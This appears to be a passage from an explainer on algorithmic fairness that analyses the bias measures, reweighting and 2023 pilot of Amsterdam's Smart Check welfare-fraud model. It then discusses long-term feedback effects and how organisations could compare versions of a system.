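Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so wrongly flagging an applicant can do real harm. The model used 15 variables, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender and nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

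Amsterdam wanted the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group who were wrongly flagged, to be equal across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
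| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model seems biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that investigators considered 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. With those proportions, lowering the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7% would still leave non-Dutch applicants with a false positive rate of 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The proportions may themselves reflect bias, since the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

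To reduce the disparity, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for the other applications. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality. Afterwards, the false positive shares were almost equal, but the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

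The city then tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The next table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Who or what did the screening | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

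In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. It also flagged more applicants than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. These comparisons cover only the gaps between groups, so they do not establish whether reweighting made non-Dutch applicants less likely to be investigated needlessly.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because it was poorly calibrated. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. If the true rates were 50% and 7% and the two populations were otherwise alike, a score of 56%, the city's threshold, would mean about a 9% chance that an applicant was worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could easily have fixed this problem, but that the reversal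 between groups is harder to explain.

Chance may account for some of the gap. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women (a relative difference of 22%), the 95% interval for the gap would run from slightly below zero to about seven percentage points. The applicants could also have changed since the earlier tests, or the reweighting could have overcorrected for the live population. The city would need to compare the original and reweighted models on the same pilot applications to separate these explanations.

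The project team wanted to test for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the team could not say definitively that the model did not discriminate, and Groot Wassink said it would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. A spokesperson later said the city had not checked for bias between applicants with and without children.

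The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Effects that take longer to appear

The Meta advertisements each ran for one day and the Amsterdam pilot lasted a few months, too short a time to show how people respond to a system over the long run. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes several ways decisions can change the data a model later receives. People from a group with low admission rates may stop applying to a college. Charging a higher interest rate to someone considered risky makes them more likely to default. Lenders also get repayment data only for the people they lend to.

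Parity constraints could help or harm a group through their later effects. If a lender approved more people from a group it used to reject, it would have better records about that group, which could improve later models. But borrowers who default end up with lower credit scores, so a loan that counts as a gain when it is approved can leave the borrower worse off.

A gap can also shrink because poorly served people leave. Suppose 60 people with strong accents and 40 people with mild accents use a speech recognition system, which has an error rate of 40% for the first group and 15% for the second. The average error rate is 30%. If half of the people with strong accents stop using the system, the average among the remaining users falls to 26%, although the system has not improved for anyone.

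Organisations could learn more by comparing versions of a system. Meta could assign users at random to receive housing advertisements with or without VRS, then count how many people in each demographic group see them. A city could score every application with both the original and the reweighted model, and have investigators review a random sample without knowing either score. It could then report how many people each model would have wrongly flagged in each group, and how many applications with errors it would have missed.
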